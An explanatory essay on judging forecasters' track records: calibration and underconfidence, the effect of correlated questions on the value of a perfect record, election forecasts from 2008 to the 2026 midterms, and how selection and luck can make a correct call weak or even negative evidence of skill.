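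In the essay's simulations, making forecasts more or less confident changed the expected score more than the actual one, while random errors mostly worsened the actual score. Comparing the two scores should therefore help to distinguish timidity from ignorance, though not always, since random errors can also make forecasts overconfident. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything will also have no difference between the scores. The essay has no data on real forecasters, so it offers a way to look for underconfidence but no evidence of how common it is.

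### Are good forecasters underconfident?

The best evidence on individuals comes from a three-year tournament on world events, sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence services. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions. On average, the forecasters were 65.4% confident in the outcome they thought most likely and were right 63.3% of the time, so they were slightly overconfident. Overconfidence was worst at the top of the scale. Events that forecasters called certain happened only 84% of the time, less often than events they gave a 95% chance, which happened 90% of the time.

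Training and teamwork brought the forecasters closer to calibration without making them underconfident. Untrained people working alone were overconfident by 4.3 points, compared with 0.7 points for people who worked in teams and had an hour of training. Training mostly lowered their confidence, and teamwork mostly raised their hit rate. In the second year, many rated themselves, on average, as less expert than the other people answering the same question, so modesty about one's expertise evidently doesn't guarantee cautious probabilities.

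The organizers had chosen hard questions, and Moore and colleagues note that people tend to be less overconfident on easier ones. They also left out the "superforecasters", whom the project had selected for accuracy. Karvetski (2021), in *Superforecasters*, compared superforecasters with the public on 108 questions. The superforecasters' probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 1.4 percentage points, against 6.8 for the public, with no noticeable bias towards overconfidence. Karvetski concludes that people can take a superforecaster's probability at face value. The paper's publisher sells superforecasters' predictions, but marked underconfidence on these questions would have made the average gap larger.

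Good forecasters can also be badly overconfident in an unfamiliar field. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters in one tournament gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that AI models later achieved on three benchmarks. Specialists gave the same results 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. The three results are closely related, so they aren't three separate failures, but they are hard to reconcile with a general rule that good forecasters are too cautious.

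The earlier calculation gave a 20% starting probability to a forecaster who says 80% and is right 95% of the time. These findings suggest a lower figure. Moore and colleagues report how much the gap between confidence and hit rate varied from person to person. If that variation followed a bell curve, between about 2% and 8% of forecasters, depending on training and teamwork, were underconfident by 15 points or more. This estimate is rough because the data cover all levels of confidence, not just 80%, and some of the variation must be luck.

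Suppose that underconfidence starts at 5% and the other 15% goes to calibration. After ten hits, the probability that she is underconfident is 19% rather than 51%, and the probability that she is calibrated is 50%. The probability of an arranged record still starts at 5% and ends at 31%. The record still favours underconfidence over calibration by 5.6 to 1, but that no longer overcomes the starting odds.

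A small part of the gap may also be deliberate. Paleka and colleagues show that when a dataset sometimes records the wrong outcome, forecasters can improve their log scores by avoiding extreme probabilities. They mention error rates of 1% to 5% when an AI search tool decides how questions resolved. If 3% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, an event with a true probability of 99% will be recorded as happening about 96% of the time. This could justify lowering 99% to 96% but couldn't explain lowering 95% to 80%.

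### Why averages are too cautious

The average of many forecasts can be underconfident even when each forecaster is well calibrated. Suppose three people start at 50% on some question, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that is four times as likely if the answer is "yes" as if it is "no". Each should say 80%, so the average is 80%. But someone with all three pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by four for each piece, getting 64 to 1, or 98.5%. The average is too low because each person has only one of the three pieces of evidence.

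If all three had read the same article, 80% would be correct, so the right adjustment depends on how much their information overlaps. Moore and colleagues describe two studies from the same research project on "extremizing", which means pushing a combined forecast further from 50%. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) offers a method that works on the logarithm of the odds and allows for overlapping information. *Two reasons to make aggregated probability forecasts more extreme* (Baron, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) justifies extremizing theoretically and presents evidence that it helps.

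The starting probability of underconfidence therefore depends on who made the ten calls. If the 80% figures were averages from a large crowd with varied sources, underconfidence would be a natural explanation for ten hits, and its starting probability should be well above 5%. The tournament data suggest a much lower probability for a single forecaster.

### Objections to calibration as a standard

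If a forecaster gives ten events an 80% chance each and all ten happen, she can be called underconfident whether her forecasts are written as 80% on "yes" or 20% on "no". Confidence here means distance from 50%, and both numbers are equally far from it and should have been further away. The choice of side doesn't affect the product test or the e-value either, because they use only the probability she gave to what actually happened.

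Averaging a forecaster's record can hide underconfidence. Suppose she says 80% for five events that all happen and 20% for five that don't. Her average probability for "yes" is 50%, and "yes" is the answer half the time, so she appears perfectly calibrated. The underconfidence is visible only when you look at the side she favoured on each question, which she gave an 80% chance each time and which was right all ten times.

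The choice of 50% as the neutral point is also a convention. If the ten questions were of a kind that resolves "yes" 95% of the time, a forecaster with no special knowledge should say 95%. Someone who says 80% has moved towards "no", and ten "yes" answers suggest that she trusted her own judgement too much. By the usual definition she is still underconfident, since 80% is closer to 50% than it should have been. The arithmetic shows only that her probabilities were too low. Whether that came from caution or from too much trust in her own judgement depends on the base rate she should have started from.

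A more serious objection is that calibration can penalize the more useful forecast. Paleka and colleagues credit this point to Eigil Rischel's *Against calibration* (2023). They illustrate it with the conclave discussed earlier, in which the forecaster who picks out five front-runners looks worse calibrated than the one who gives every cardinal a 1% chance.

By the usual definition, the better-informed forecaster was overconfident about the front-runners, because she gave each a 90% chance of losing and only 80% of them lost. But an ignorant forecaster would have given each a 1% chance of winning. Compared with that baseline, she was too timid in raising the chance only to 10%, since 20% of them won.

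Proper scores separate the two forecasters more clearly. Her average Brier score is 0.0085, against 0.0099 for the forecaster who gave everyone 1%, and the difference between their total log scores corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 11 in her favour. Calibration is a poor way to choose between forecasters, but it is still worth checking because it shows whether people can take a probability at face value.

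A gap in calibration also doesn't prove that a forecaster reasoned badly. Dorst points out that even a perfectly rational person will look underconfident if we consider only the answers she got right, because all of them are true and her average confidence in them was below 100%. However good a forecaster's probabilities were, the same gap will appear if someone shows us her record because it has no misses.

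## Dependent questions: many calls, few tests

The product test for underconfidence multiplies the chances of the individual correct calls, which is valid only if the questions are independent, and questions about the same election rarely are. Suppose our forecaster relies on the polls and calls ten close Senate races, all for the same party. In four elections out of five, the polls are accurate or underestimate that party's support, and each call has a 90% chance of being right. In the fifth, they overestimate its support in every state, and each call has only a 40% chance. Over many elections she is right 80% of the time (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40%), so her stated 80% is correct.

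The polling error is a shared factor, a single fact that moves the answers to many questions together. It makes both very good and very bad records more common. Compared with independent questions, it raises her chance of ten hits from 11% to 28% and her chance of four or fewer from 0.6% to 13%.

Polls do go wrong in this way. Fisher (2026), in *US midterms 2026*, notes that the 2020 polls gave the Democrats a lead of about seven points in the House vote, but the party won by three. Irizarry (2016), in *Not all forecasters got it wrong*, points out that in the 2016 presidential election the chance of upsets in all of Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan was much higher than the product of the three separate chances.

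### The effective number of questions

Correlation, written r, measures how closely two calls hang together. If each has a chance p of being right, then

r = (chance that both are right − p²) / (p(1 − p))

The correlation r between whether one call is right and whether another is right is 0 for independent calls and 1 for calls that are always right or wrong together. In the polling example, any two calls are both right 68% of the time, compared with 64% for independent calls, so r is 0.04/0.16, or 0.25.

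Over n independent calls, the hit rate has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, which measures how much it would differ from one record to the next through luck alone. If every pair of calls has correlation r, the variance is 1 + (n − 1)r times as large. A smaller number of independent calls would have produced the same variance, and that number is the effective number of questions:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

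Ten questions count as 3.6 independent questions at r = 0.2 and 1.8 at r = 0.5. *The Effective Sample Size and an Alternative Small-Sample Degrees-of-Freedom Method* (Faes, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2009) shows that the formula applies to yes-or-no outcomes as well as to measurements. It also shows how much a small correlation matters when the groups are large. In two cancer trials with a total of 793 patients, survival times within each trial had a correlation of only 0.038, yet the patients counted as 49 independent ones.

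Each additional question of the same kind helps less, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. At r = 0.2 the limit is five, and all 50 states plus the District of Columbia count as 4.6 independent questions. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) therefore argue in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* that more states cannot make up for a shortage of elections. Separate elections do help if the polling errors in one are unrelated to those in the next. At r = 0.2, ten calls spread evenly over two elections count as 5.6, and ten spread evenly over five elections count as 8.3.

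The ceiling also disappears if the correlation weakens as questions get further apart, as it might in a series of weekly questions about inflation. Faes and colleagues calculate that ten questions count as 4, rather than 1.8, if neighbouring questions have a correlation of 0.5 and the correlation halves with each further step.

The correlation that matters is between hits, and it depends on the calls as well as the answers. If she had called five races for each party, a national polling error would have helped half her calls and hurt the rest. With correlations of 0.2 between calls for the same party and −0.2 between calls for opposite parties, her ten calls would count as 12.5 independent ones. A forecaster who gets close races right in both directions has therefore passed a harder test than one whose correct calls all favour the same party.

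### The chance of ten hits

Putting the effective number into the product formula can give the wrong chance of a perfect record. The effective number comes from variances alone, and records with the same variance can have very different chances of being perfect. For a calibrated forecaster, the formula would give a 0.8³·⁶ chance of ten hits, or 45%, at r = 0.2, and 67% at r = 0.5. Both figures are too high on the model below.

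The beta-binomial model is a standard way to calculate the whole distribution. It supposes that each batch of questions has its own hit rate, high in some elections and low in others, drawn from a flexible curve called a beta distribution. For an unbroken record the arithmetic is simple. After k straight hits, the chance that the next call is also a hit is

(p(1 − r) + kr) / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With p = 0.8 and r = 0.2, the first call has an 80% chance of being correct. If every earlier call was correct, the chance rises to 84% for the second, 87% for the third and 94% for the tenth. Multiplying all ten chances gives a 32% chance of a perfect record. The table repeats the calculation for other correlations and for two of the rival explanations from earlier.

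| r | Effective number | Calibrated at 80% | True rate 95% | Coin-flipper | Bayes factor, 80% over coin-flipper | Bayes factor, 95% over 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11% | 60% | 0.1% | 110 | 5.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 32% | 76% | 4% | 8.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 54% | 86% | 18% | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 95% | 50% | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The last column gives the evidence for underconfidence, which is modest for independent questions and small at r = 0.5. Rejecting a stated 80% at the 5% level takes 14 straight hits if the questions are independent, 129 at r = 0.2, and about 1.5 million at r = 0.5.

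The evidence for skill shrinks even faster, from 110 to 1.6. If the questions are fully dependent, she has in effect made one call, and someone who is right 80% of the time is only 1.6 times as likely to get it right as someone who guesses. The coin-flipper in the table tosses one coin for the shared factor, like a partisan who always expects a good year for his own side. Someone who tossed a separate coin for each race would still have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right.

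Dependence also weakens the suspicion that somebody arranged the record, because it makes an honest forecaster much more likely to have a perfect one. With the starting probabilities used earlier, ten independent hits gave a 21% probability that the record was arranged and a 79% probability that it came from ability. At r = 0.2, the figures are 13% and 86%.

These figures depend on the model as well as on r. The polling example, with its two kinds of election, has a correlation of 0.25 and a 28% chance of ten hits. The beta-binomial model gives 36% for the same correlation. The gap is wider for long records, and in the polling example 27 straight hits would be enough to reject the stated 80%. The exact percentages are only a rough guide, but in both models a shared factor makes a perfect record much less surprising.

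The betting test described earlier can fail too. It assumes that her 80% stays the right probability for each call after the previous results are known. If she makes all her calls on the eve of an election and the questions are fully dependent, one hit guarantees the rest. Even if her 80% is right, all eighteen calls will hit four times out of five. Each time, a sceptic who bets on a 95% hit rate will turn £1 into more than £20 and wrongly reject her probabilities. If she states a new probability after each result, the test is valid however closely the questions are linked, because she can take the earlier results into account.

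### FiveThirtyEight in 2008 and 2012

Nate Silver, who founded the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight, correctly predicted the presidential winner in 50 of 51 contests (the states and the District of Columbia) in 2008 and in all 51 in 2012. The second result made him famous. Soon afterward, the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, published a comparison of Silver with his rivals. Gwern Branwen did most of the work on it.

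Few of the 51 contests were in much doubt. Anyone who copied the 2008 results onto the 2012 map would have got 49 right. According to Simply Statistics' *Nate Silver does it again! Will pundits finally accept defeat?* (2012), Silver gave one candidate at least a 90% chance in 45 contests, and that candidate always won. The post gives a range of 48% to 52% for the other six. Those must be shares of the vote, because six probabilities so close to even would have produced a much worse log score than Silver's. Silver was least certain about Florida, where he gave Barack Obama a 50.3% chance.

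Other forecasters did about as well. Simply Statistics also congratulates Simon Jackman and Sam Wang for calling the election perfectly, although Branwen's comparison has Wang narrowly missing Florida. Drew Linzer, Josh Putnam and Jackman all predicted the exact Electoral College total. Even simply averaging recent polls came close. Arnold Barnett's *Did Nate Silver beat the tortoise?* (INFORMS, 2013) compared FiveThirtyEight with Real Clear Politics, a website that used this method. Of the 30 states Real Clear Politics forecast, both named the correct winner in 29. In the other, Florida, Real Clear Politics was wrong, and Barnett counted FiveThirtyEight's forecast as a tie.

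Proper scores put Silver third among the forecasters who gave a probability for every state.

| Forecaster | Brier score, states (lower is better) | Total log score, states (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Linzer | 0.0038 | −0.93 |
| Wang and Ferguson | 0.0076 | −1.75 |
| Silver | 0.0091 | −2.06 |
| Jackman | 0.0097 | −2.25 |
| Intrade (a prediction market) | 0.0281 | −5.72 |

Wang and his co-author Ferguson scored better than Silver despite missing Florida, because a narrow miss in a near-even race lowers the score only slightly and their probabilities for other states were better. But the differences are small. If the states were independent, the log scores would give a Bayes factor of only 1.4 for Wang and Ferguson over Silver and 3.1 for Linzer over Silver. Silver best predicted the margin of victory in each state. His 2012 record was perfect only if we leave out the Senate, where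 he gave the Democrats less than a 50% chance in both Montana and North Dakota, and they won both.

Silver's log score also lets us check for underconfidence. When a forecaster has no misses, the total log score is the logarithm of the product of the stated probabilities. Silver's total of −2.06 means a perfect record had a 13% chance if the states were independent, close to the 11% for our ten calls at 80%. His 51 correct calls were therefore about as surprising as our ten, and any shared polling error would have made them less surprising.

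There was such an error, and Silver was on the right side of it. Barnett found that in the 11 states rated as toss-ups, FiveThirtyEight's estimates were consistently about 1.5 points more favourable to Obama than the poll averages, and that the polls had indeed underestimated him. He describes this as in effect an all-or-nothing bet. Had the premise been wrong, Silver could have lost to the simple average in every one of those states. (Forecasters can also make such bets deliberately, to stand out from their rivals.)

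Defending FiveThirtyEight after Donald Trump's victory in 2016, Irizarry wrote of a forecaster who gives the favourite a 70% chance in ten election cycles: "If you get it right every time then your 70% statement was wrong." That is a little too strong, but ten hits would be good evidence against the 70%, because if it were right and the cycles were independent, the chance of ten hits would be only 2.8%. The argument doesn't apply to ten states in a single election, because their results are correlated. The chance of a perfect record is then 17% if the correlation r between states is 0.2, and 38% if it is 0.5.

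In 2016 FiveThirtyEight gave Trump about a 30% chance of winning, while other forecasters gave him between 0.1% and 14%. Irizarry attributes the higher figure partly to FiveThirtyEight's model allowing for a polling error common to every state. Suppose a candidate needs upsets in three states and has a 20% chance in each. Multiplying these gives a 0.8% chance of winning all three, but the beta-binomial model with r = 0.5 gives 8.8%. A forecaster who ignores the shared factor can have the right probability in every state and still be far too confident about who will be president.

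Grimmer and colleagues think the record of presidential forecasts is far too short to establish skill. FiveThirtyEight picked the winner in three of the four elections from 2008 to 2020. They calculate that a forecaster who is right 75% of the time would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead of a coin-flipper, and that even one who is right 95% of the time would need six elections. Their calculation counts only correct calls. Predicted vote shares would contain more information, but a polling error shared by every state would affect those too.

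### What the 2026 midterms tested

A week before the midterm elections of November 2026, the news site The Contrarian published *He Called All 50 States Correctly in 2024* (2026), an interview with Zachary Donnini, head of data science at the election website VoteHub. But in 2024 Trump won all seven of the states that most people regarded as battlegrounds. Someone who tossed a separate coin for each would have had a 0.8% chance of getting all seven right. Someone who guessed the direction of the national swing and called all seven states that way would have had a 7% chance at r = 0.2, 21% at r = 0.5 and 50% if the seven always went the same way.

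The 2026 forecasts also depended on a shared factor, the error in the polls. On election day, Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026) quoted G. Elliott Morris, who runs the rival site FiftyPlusOne. He expected the Democrats to have 54 Senate seats if the polls were as wrong as in the 2018 and 2022 midterms, but only 50, short of a majority, if they were as wrong as in recent presidential years.

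The Democrats won both chambers easily. *The End of an Era* (2026), a post on Electoral-vote.com, describes a rout that extended to governorships and state legislatures, and the site's map two days after the election showed the Democrats with 54 Senate seats and two races unsettled. In March, the blogger Martin Longman had listed 15 vulnerable Republican Senate seats, assuming that the president's approval ratings would keep falling. His post *Feeling Vindicated After Best Election Night of Our Lives* (2026) reports that the Democrats won seven of them. He deserves credit for his early forecast, but mainly for one correct judgement about the president's popularity. If the ratings had recovered, most of the seven seats would probably have stayed Republican.

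Morris (2026) scored several forecasts in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*. His own site, FiftyPlusOne, had given the Democrats a 98% chance of winning the House. Silver's new site, Silver Bulletin, gave 96%, the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi about 94%, and VoteHub 89%. FiftyPlusOne's Brier score on that question was 0.0003 and VoteHub's was 0.012, about 40 times worse.

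That comparison greatly exaggerates the difference. The Bayes factor in favour of FiftyPlusOne is 98/89, or 1.1. On a single question that turns out as everyone expected, the most confident forecaster always gets the best score, so a forecast of 100% would have beaten them all. In the Senate, FiftyPlusOne gave the Democrats a 79% chance, and VoteHub's Brier score implies a probability somewhere between 52% and 64%, so the Bayes factor is between 1.2 and 1.5. The midterms were therefore weak evidence against Donnini, whose reputation from 2024 also rested on weak evidence.

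Morris also reports that FiftyPlusOne outscored Kalshi on control of each chamber every day from 1 August to the election, a total of 95 days. FiftyPlusOne gave the Democrats a higher chance than Kalshi did on each of those days, so their win guaranteed that it would win all 95 comparisons, and it would have lost all 95 if they had lost. The 95 days are therefore one test for each chamber, and the two tests were not independent, because the same wave decided both chambers.

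Grades for individual races are more informative, but they depended on when the forecasts were made. In *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (2026), Morris says that the newspaper ranked his site first over the whole campaign, while the markets did better on individual races in the final days. The extract in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) gives a similar account of the markets, in which they were no better than the forecasts for most of the campaign and improved as polls became stale. Morris sells access to his forecasts, so he has an interest in the result, but he also reported that Silver Bulletin came out ahead of his site across six measures of accuracy.

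Hundreds of races still don't amount to hundreds of independent tests. Call the Map's *Prediction game results* lists 54 entries in a contest to predict the midterms. With 473 races scored, the winner had 453 right and the site's own forecast had 442. On a points system that also counted margins, 31 entries outscored that forecast. A player who simply expected a better year for the Democrats could have gained on many close races at once. The totals alone don't show which players did that and which knew more about particular districts.

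A single election can test local knowledge through the differences between races. A national swing moves every race in roughly the same direction, so it mostly cancels out of comparisons between them. A forecaster who predicted that the Democrats would do five points better in Ohio than in Texas can be right whichever way the country swings. Faes and colleagues show that a correlation of r even helps with such comparisons, because n measurements of a suitable difference count as n/(1 − r). One election can therefore provide many tests of whether a forecaster understands how the states differ, but only one test of whether she can predict the national swing.

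Forecasts of AI progress can share a factor in the same way, since one fast trend may raise scores on many benchmarks. For example, in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, superforecasters thought three benchmark results were less likely than specialists did. If the three results were independent, the Bayes factor in favour of the specialists would be 17. If they were as closely linked as the stated probabilities allow, each group's probability for all three would equal its lowest probability for any one of them, and the Bayes factor would be 3.

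### Estimating the correlation

It is impossible to tell from an unbroken record alone whether the questions were correlated or the forecaster was underconfident, because the results are the same in both cases. A calibrated forecaster who says 80% on ten questions correlated at r = 0.6 has a 59.8% chance of getting all ten right. A forecaster who says 80% but is right 95% of the time on independent questions has a 59.9% chance.

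Records from several elections help because they show whether misses come in clusters, but a handful of elections is not enough. Faes and colleagues simulated yes-or-no outcomes in five groups of 50 and estimated the correlation from the data. They then used the effective number in a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time, but the actual rate was 11% to 13%.

The alternative is to get r from outside the record. Irizarry notes that a single election cycle is not enough to estimate the polls' shared bias, but past elections show how large it tends to be. In 2016, FiveThirtyEight appeared to use a standard error of about two points for this bias.

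*The Polls and the U.S. Presidential Election in 2020 …. and 2024* (2023) estimates correlations between states from how often each pair chose the same party in the presidential elections from 1976 to 2016. It uses these correlations to test FiveThirtyEight's 2020 forecasts and concludes that the site did an excellent job of predicting each state's winner, though it modestly underestimated Trump's vote share.

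The method is ingenious but imprecise, because that period had only 11 elections. For two calls for the same party at 80% each, r would be 0.15 if the two states had agreed in eight of those elections, 0.43 if they had agreed in nine, and 0.72 if they had agreed in ten. Some of the agreement is also predictable. Two safe Republican states vote alike every time, but a forecaster already knows that, and only the correlation between surprises matters for her record.

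Borrowing r from another set of questions can also mislead. *A new dependence parameter approach*, a paper on medical trials, warns that the correlation between yes-or-no outcomes depends on how common the outcome is. The same polling error produces a higher correlation between two near-even races than between two races at 98%, so an r from battleground states would exaggerate the dependence among safe states.

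Without a good estimate of r, it is sensible to try a range of values and see which conclusions hold throughout. The ten-call record favours a calibrated forecaster over the coin-flipper at any value from r = 0 to r = 1, but near r = 1 it provides almost no evidence. A cautious reader can treat all the calls from one election as a single test of the forecaster's view of the national mood, but this is too harsh if her state calls also reflected local knowledge.

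Forecast organizers can avoid much of the problem by asking about unrelated subjects, or by letting one question resolve before asking the next. They can also ask the forecaster for the chance that all her calls will be right. If she gives each of ten calls an 80% chance, an answer of 11% for the full set means she is treating them as independent, while 50% implies a correlation of about 0.44 on the beta-binomial model. Her answer can be scored as one more forecast, and no one else has to guess the correlation r.

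## Luck: the forecasters who were not noticed

People usually hear about a forecaster because of her record. Someone notices ten correct calls in a row and talks about them, while nobody talks about the forecasters who got six.

Suppose that 1,024 people answer the same ten yes-or-no questions by flipping coins. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of a perfect record, so on average one of them will have one. If the coins are independent, the chance that at least one person gets all ten right is

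1 − (1023/1024)¹⁰²⁴ = 63%

*What we can learn from Paul the Octopus* discusses an octopus that became famous during the 2010 football World Cup for picking eight winners in a row. A coin-flipper has a 1 in 256 chance of doing that, but millions of people also made predictions, so a few perfect records were to be expected. The article also mentions Bill Miller, a fund manager who beat the S&P 500 share index 15 years running. A coin-flipper has a 1 in 32,768 chance of doing that, but among 10,000 coin-flipping managers, there is a 26% chance that at least one will succeed over a given 15 years.

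### Named in advance or picked afterwards

Suppose one of the 1,024 forecasters is right 80% of the time and the other 1,023 flip coins. You pick a name at random before the questions resolve, and that person gets all ten right. The Bayes factor for skill over coin-flipping is 110, but the starting odds were 1 to 1,023, so the probability that you picked the skilled forecaster is about 10%. If you instead wait for the results and pick at random from the people with perfect records, the probability is also about 10%.

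Picking a forecaster afterwards does not in itself weaken her record. But an unknown winner starts with the same low odds of skill as everyone else in the field, whereas people seldom name a forecaster in advance without some reason to think she is good. If her earlier work had persuaded you that she had an even chance of being skilled, ten correct calls would raise that chance above 99%. Reasons to expect skill need not come from forecasting records. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* found that psychological traits help predict who will do well when little other information is available, and that past performance becomes the better guide as results accumulate.

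A perfect record somewhere in the field is also almost no evidence that the field contains any skill. The chance of at least one is 63% if everybody flips coins and 67% if one person is right 80% of the time, which gives a Bayes factor of 1.06. (The same problem arises when someone tests many AI models and reports the best.)

The obvious remedy is to test forecasters again, as the tournament that produced the superforecasters did. According to a post about Philip Tetlock's book on them on the blog Slate Star Codex, about 70% of the first year's superforecasters kept that status in the second year. If the first year's ranking had been pure luck, they would have had no better chance than anyone else of earning it in the second. The correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65, which is high but leaves room for luck. A forecaster two standard deviations above average in the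 first year should expect to be about 1.3 above in the second.

In *Good Night, and Good Luck*, a review of research on luck in management, Liu and De Rond (2016) explain that this kind of decline happens because extreme performance tends to go with extreme luck, which seldom repeats. They also note that luck matters more after a field has lost its weakest members, because the survivors differ less in skill. If skill and luck contribute equally to the variance in results at first, and filtering cuts the variance in skill to a quarter of its original value, luck's share rises from 50% to 80%. The winner of a contest among experts may therefore owe more to luck than the winner of an open contest.

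### The stockbroker's letters

In a well-known swindle, a stockbroker writes to 1,024 strangers. He tells half of them that a certain share will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. A week later he writes only to the 512 who received the correct prediction, and he splits them the same way. After ten weeks and 2,046 letters, one person has received ten correct predictions and no wrong ones. The broker then offers to sell that person an eleventh prediction.

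Independent coin-flippers produce at least one perfect record 63% of the time, but the broker's letters always produce exactly one. The same halving can happen without a swindler. *Survivorship Bias* (2010) gives the example of someone who consults 1,000 experts, all of them guessing, about a share and keeps asking only those who have been right so far. After eight rounds about four remain, and they may well believe in their own intelligence or timing.

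Any one recipient of the ten letters had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten correct predictions from a swindler. An honest broker who is right 80% of the time, and sends everyone the same letter, would give that recipient ten correct predictions 10.7% of the time. Ten correct predictions are therefore about 110 times as likely from this broker as from a swindler, the same ratio as for a broker compared with a coin-flipper. The recipient should worry about the starting odds, because brokers with that much skill have little reason to write to strangers. If there is one of them for every 1,000 swindlers, and all write to the same number of people, the probability that the sender is honest is only about 10% even after ten correct letters. The eleventh prediction then has a 53% chance of being right.

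Now suppose the broker prints the ten letters in an advertisement. A swindler can always find one customer with a perfect set, while an honest broker has such a set only 10.7% of the time. For a reader of the advertisement, the same letters are therefore 9.3 times as likely to come from a swindler as from an honest broker, if the two were equally likely beforehand.

Knowing about selection may not be enough to correct for it. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed people a set of successful companies whose founders had either all graduated from college or all dropped out, then asked them to bet on a new company. The participants acknowledged that the examples were biased, but the examples still affected their beliefs.

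### When a correct call suggests poor judgement

Picking winners from a large field can make their success almost useless as evidence of skill, but if the field consists of skilled forecasters and coin-flippers, it can't make success evidence against skill. Success counts against a forecaster only if less able forecasters are more likely to achieve it.

Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2022), in *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders*, imagine equal numbers of capable and incapable people. If 50% of the capable people and 5% of the incapable people succeed at something, 91% of those who succeed are capable. If the two percentages are swapped, 91% of those who succeed are incapable.

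Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. A forecaster who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts an extreme event, because such events are rare. Forecasters who trust their intuition and overreact to signals predict them more often, and so are more likely to be right when one happens, as NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains.

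As a made-up example, suppose that sales of new products follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For each product, a forecaster sees a signal equal to true sales plus an error with the same spread. Half the variation in the signal is error, so a careful forecaster predicts half the signal's value, while an overreacting forecaster predicts the full value. Sales above 2 count as a big hit, which about one product in 44 achieves.

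| | Careful forecaster | Overreacting forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Share of big hits correctly predicted | 6% | 64% |
| Share of predicted big hits that happen | 61% | 18% |

The overreacting forecaster is worse. His average squared error is twice the other forecaster's, and he raises more than four false alarms for every big hit he predicts. But he correctly predicts ten times as many big hits. If the two types are equally common, a forecaster who has just predicted a big hit correctly is 91% likely to be an overreactor.

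This reversal depends on people noticing the hits and ignoring the false alarms, so it doesn't count against a forecaster with ten correct calls out of ten if those were all the calls she made. A forecaster who overreacts will be right less than 80% of the time when she says 80%, so ten hits out of ten are evidence against overreaction. The reversal can apply to a forecaster known for one or two spectacular successes, whose other predictions nobody has counted.

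### Evidence from the laboratory and the *Wall Street Journal*

Denrell and Fang tested the idea in two laboratory experiments and on the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters. In an interview about the research, Denrell (2013), in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, reports that participants in the laboratory who made wild but successful bets were on average the worst predictors. He thinks that personality led them to make such bets. (Elsewhere people may have other reasons, such as attracting television viewers.)

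The survey covered three years of forecasts for interest rates and inflation. The analyst who correctly predicted six unusual outcomes, more than anyone else, had the worst overall accuracy. His forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

In the last period studied, the most accurate forecaster was Sung Won Sohn, one of the few to expect high inflation. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans, which suggested to him that people had plenty of money to spend. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* notes that he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two periods. Sohn is a single case, and the overall pattern in the survey is better evidence.

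In the interview, Denrell says that correct extreme predictions indicate poor judgement, but also that successful bold predictions don't signal competence "at all". The second claim is weaker, since it implies only that a bold success is uninformative. The survey result supports the stronger claim, at least for those forecasters in those years.

Daily Speculations, a website associated with the investor Victor Niederhoffer, published a hostile review of the study. The reviewer objected that the data ran only from mid-2002 to mid-2005 and asked why the researchers had not used more years or newer ones. I think this is the best of the objections, because all the forecasters faced the same economy. How good someone who always expects high inflation looks will depend on whether those three years were calm or turbulent, so studying dozens of forecasters does not make up for covering so few years.

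The review also criticizes the measure, which counted a forecast as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average forecast. This threshold is strange for interest rates. The US Federal Reserve held its main rate at 1% from mid-2003 to mid-2004, and when the average forecast is 1%, a forecast of 1.3% counts as extreme. The same error is also larger in percentage terms when the figures are small.

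According to the review, the correlation between a forecaster's share of correct extreme forecasts and average error was 0.53. The reviewer thought this was inevitable, because people who often stray from the average have bigger errors. That is true, but it is also roughly what Denrell and Fang argued. The correlation doesn't show whether a correct extreme call still counts against a forecaster once we know how many extreme calls she made. In the product sales example it would not, because the careful forecaster's extreme calls are more reliable.

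Rudolf Hauser raised a different objection in an exchange with Niederhoffer on the same website. He imagined someone who foresaw the financial collapse of 2008 for valid reasons but got the timing wrong. Anyone who acted on those forecasts might have had some poor years but would have avoided the collapse. Average error gives no extra weight to the quarters in which a wrong forecast would have been ruinous. In the example above, the overreacting forecaster warns of 64% of extreme events and the careful one warns of 6%, so someone who can tolerate several false alarms might reasonably prefer the overreactor. Hauser advised listening to a forecaster's reasoning, since being right once for good reasons does not guarantee being right again.

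Denrell does not apply the argument to every famous success. When asked about Nate Silver's 2012 forecasts, he replied that Silver had mostly said what others were saying, but more precisely, and seemed to be a good predictor. Several of Silver's rivals did about as well, which fits Denrell's view that their forecasts were mostly similar.

### Why the very best may be less able than the next best

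Denrell and Liu argued in 2012 that exceptional success can also be a good sign of competence, yet a weaker one than slightly less success. As Denrell, Liu and Maslach summarize the explanation, an exceptional result suggests that early luck made later success more likely, so the result is an unreliable guide to competence.

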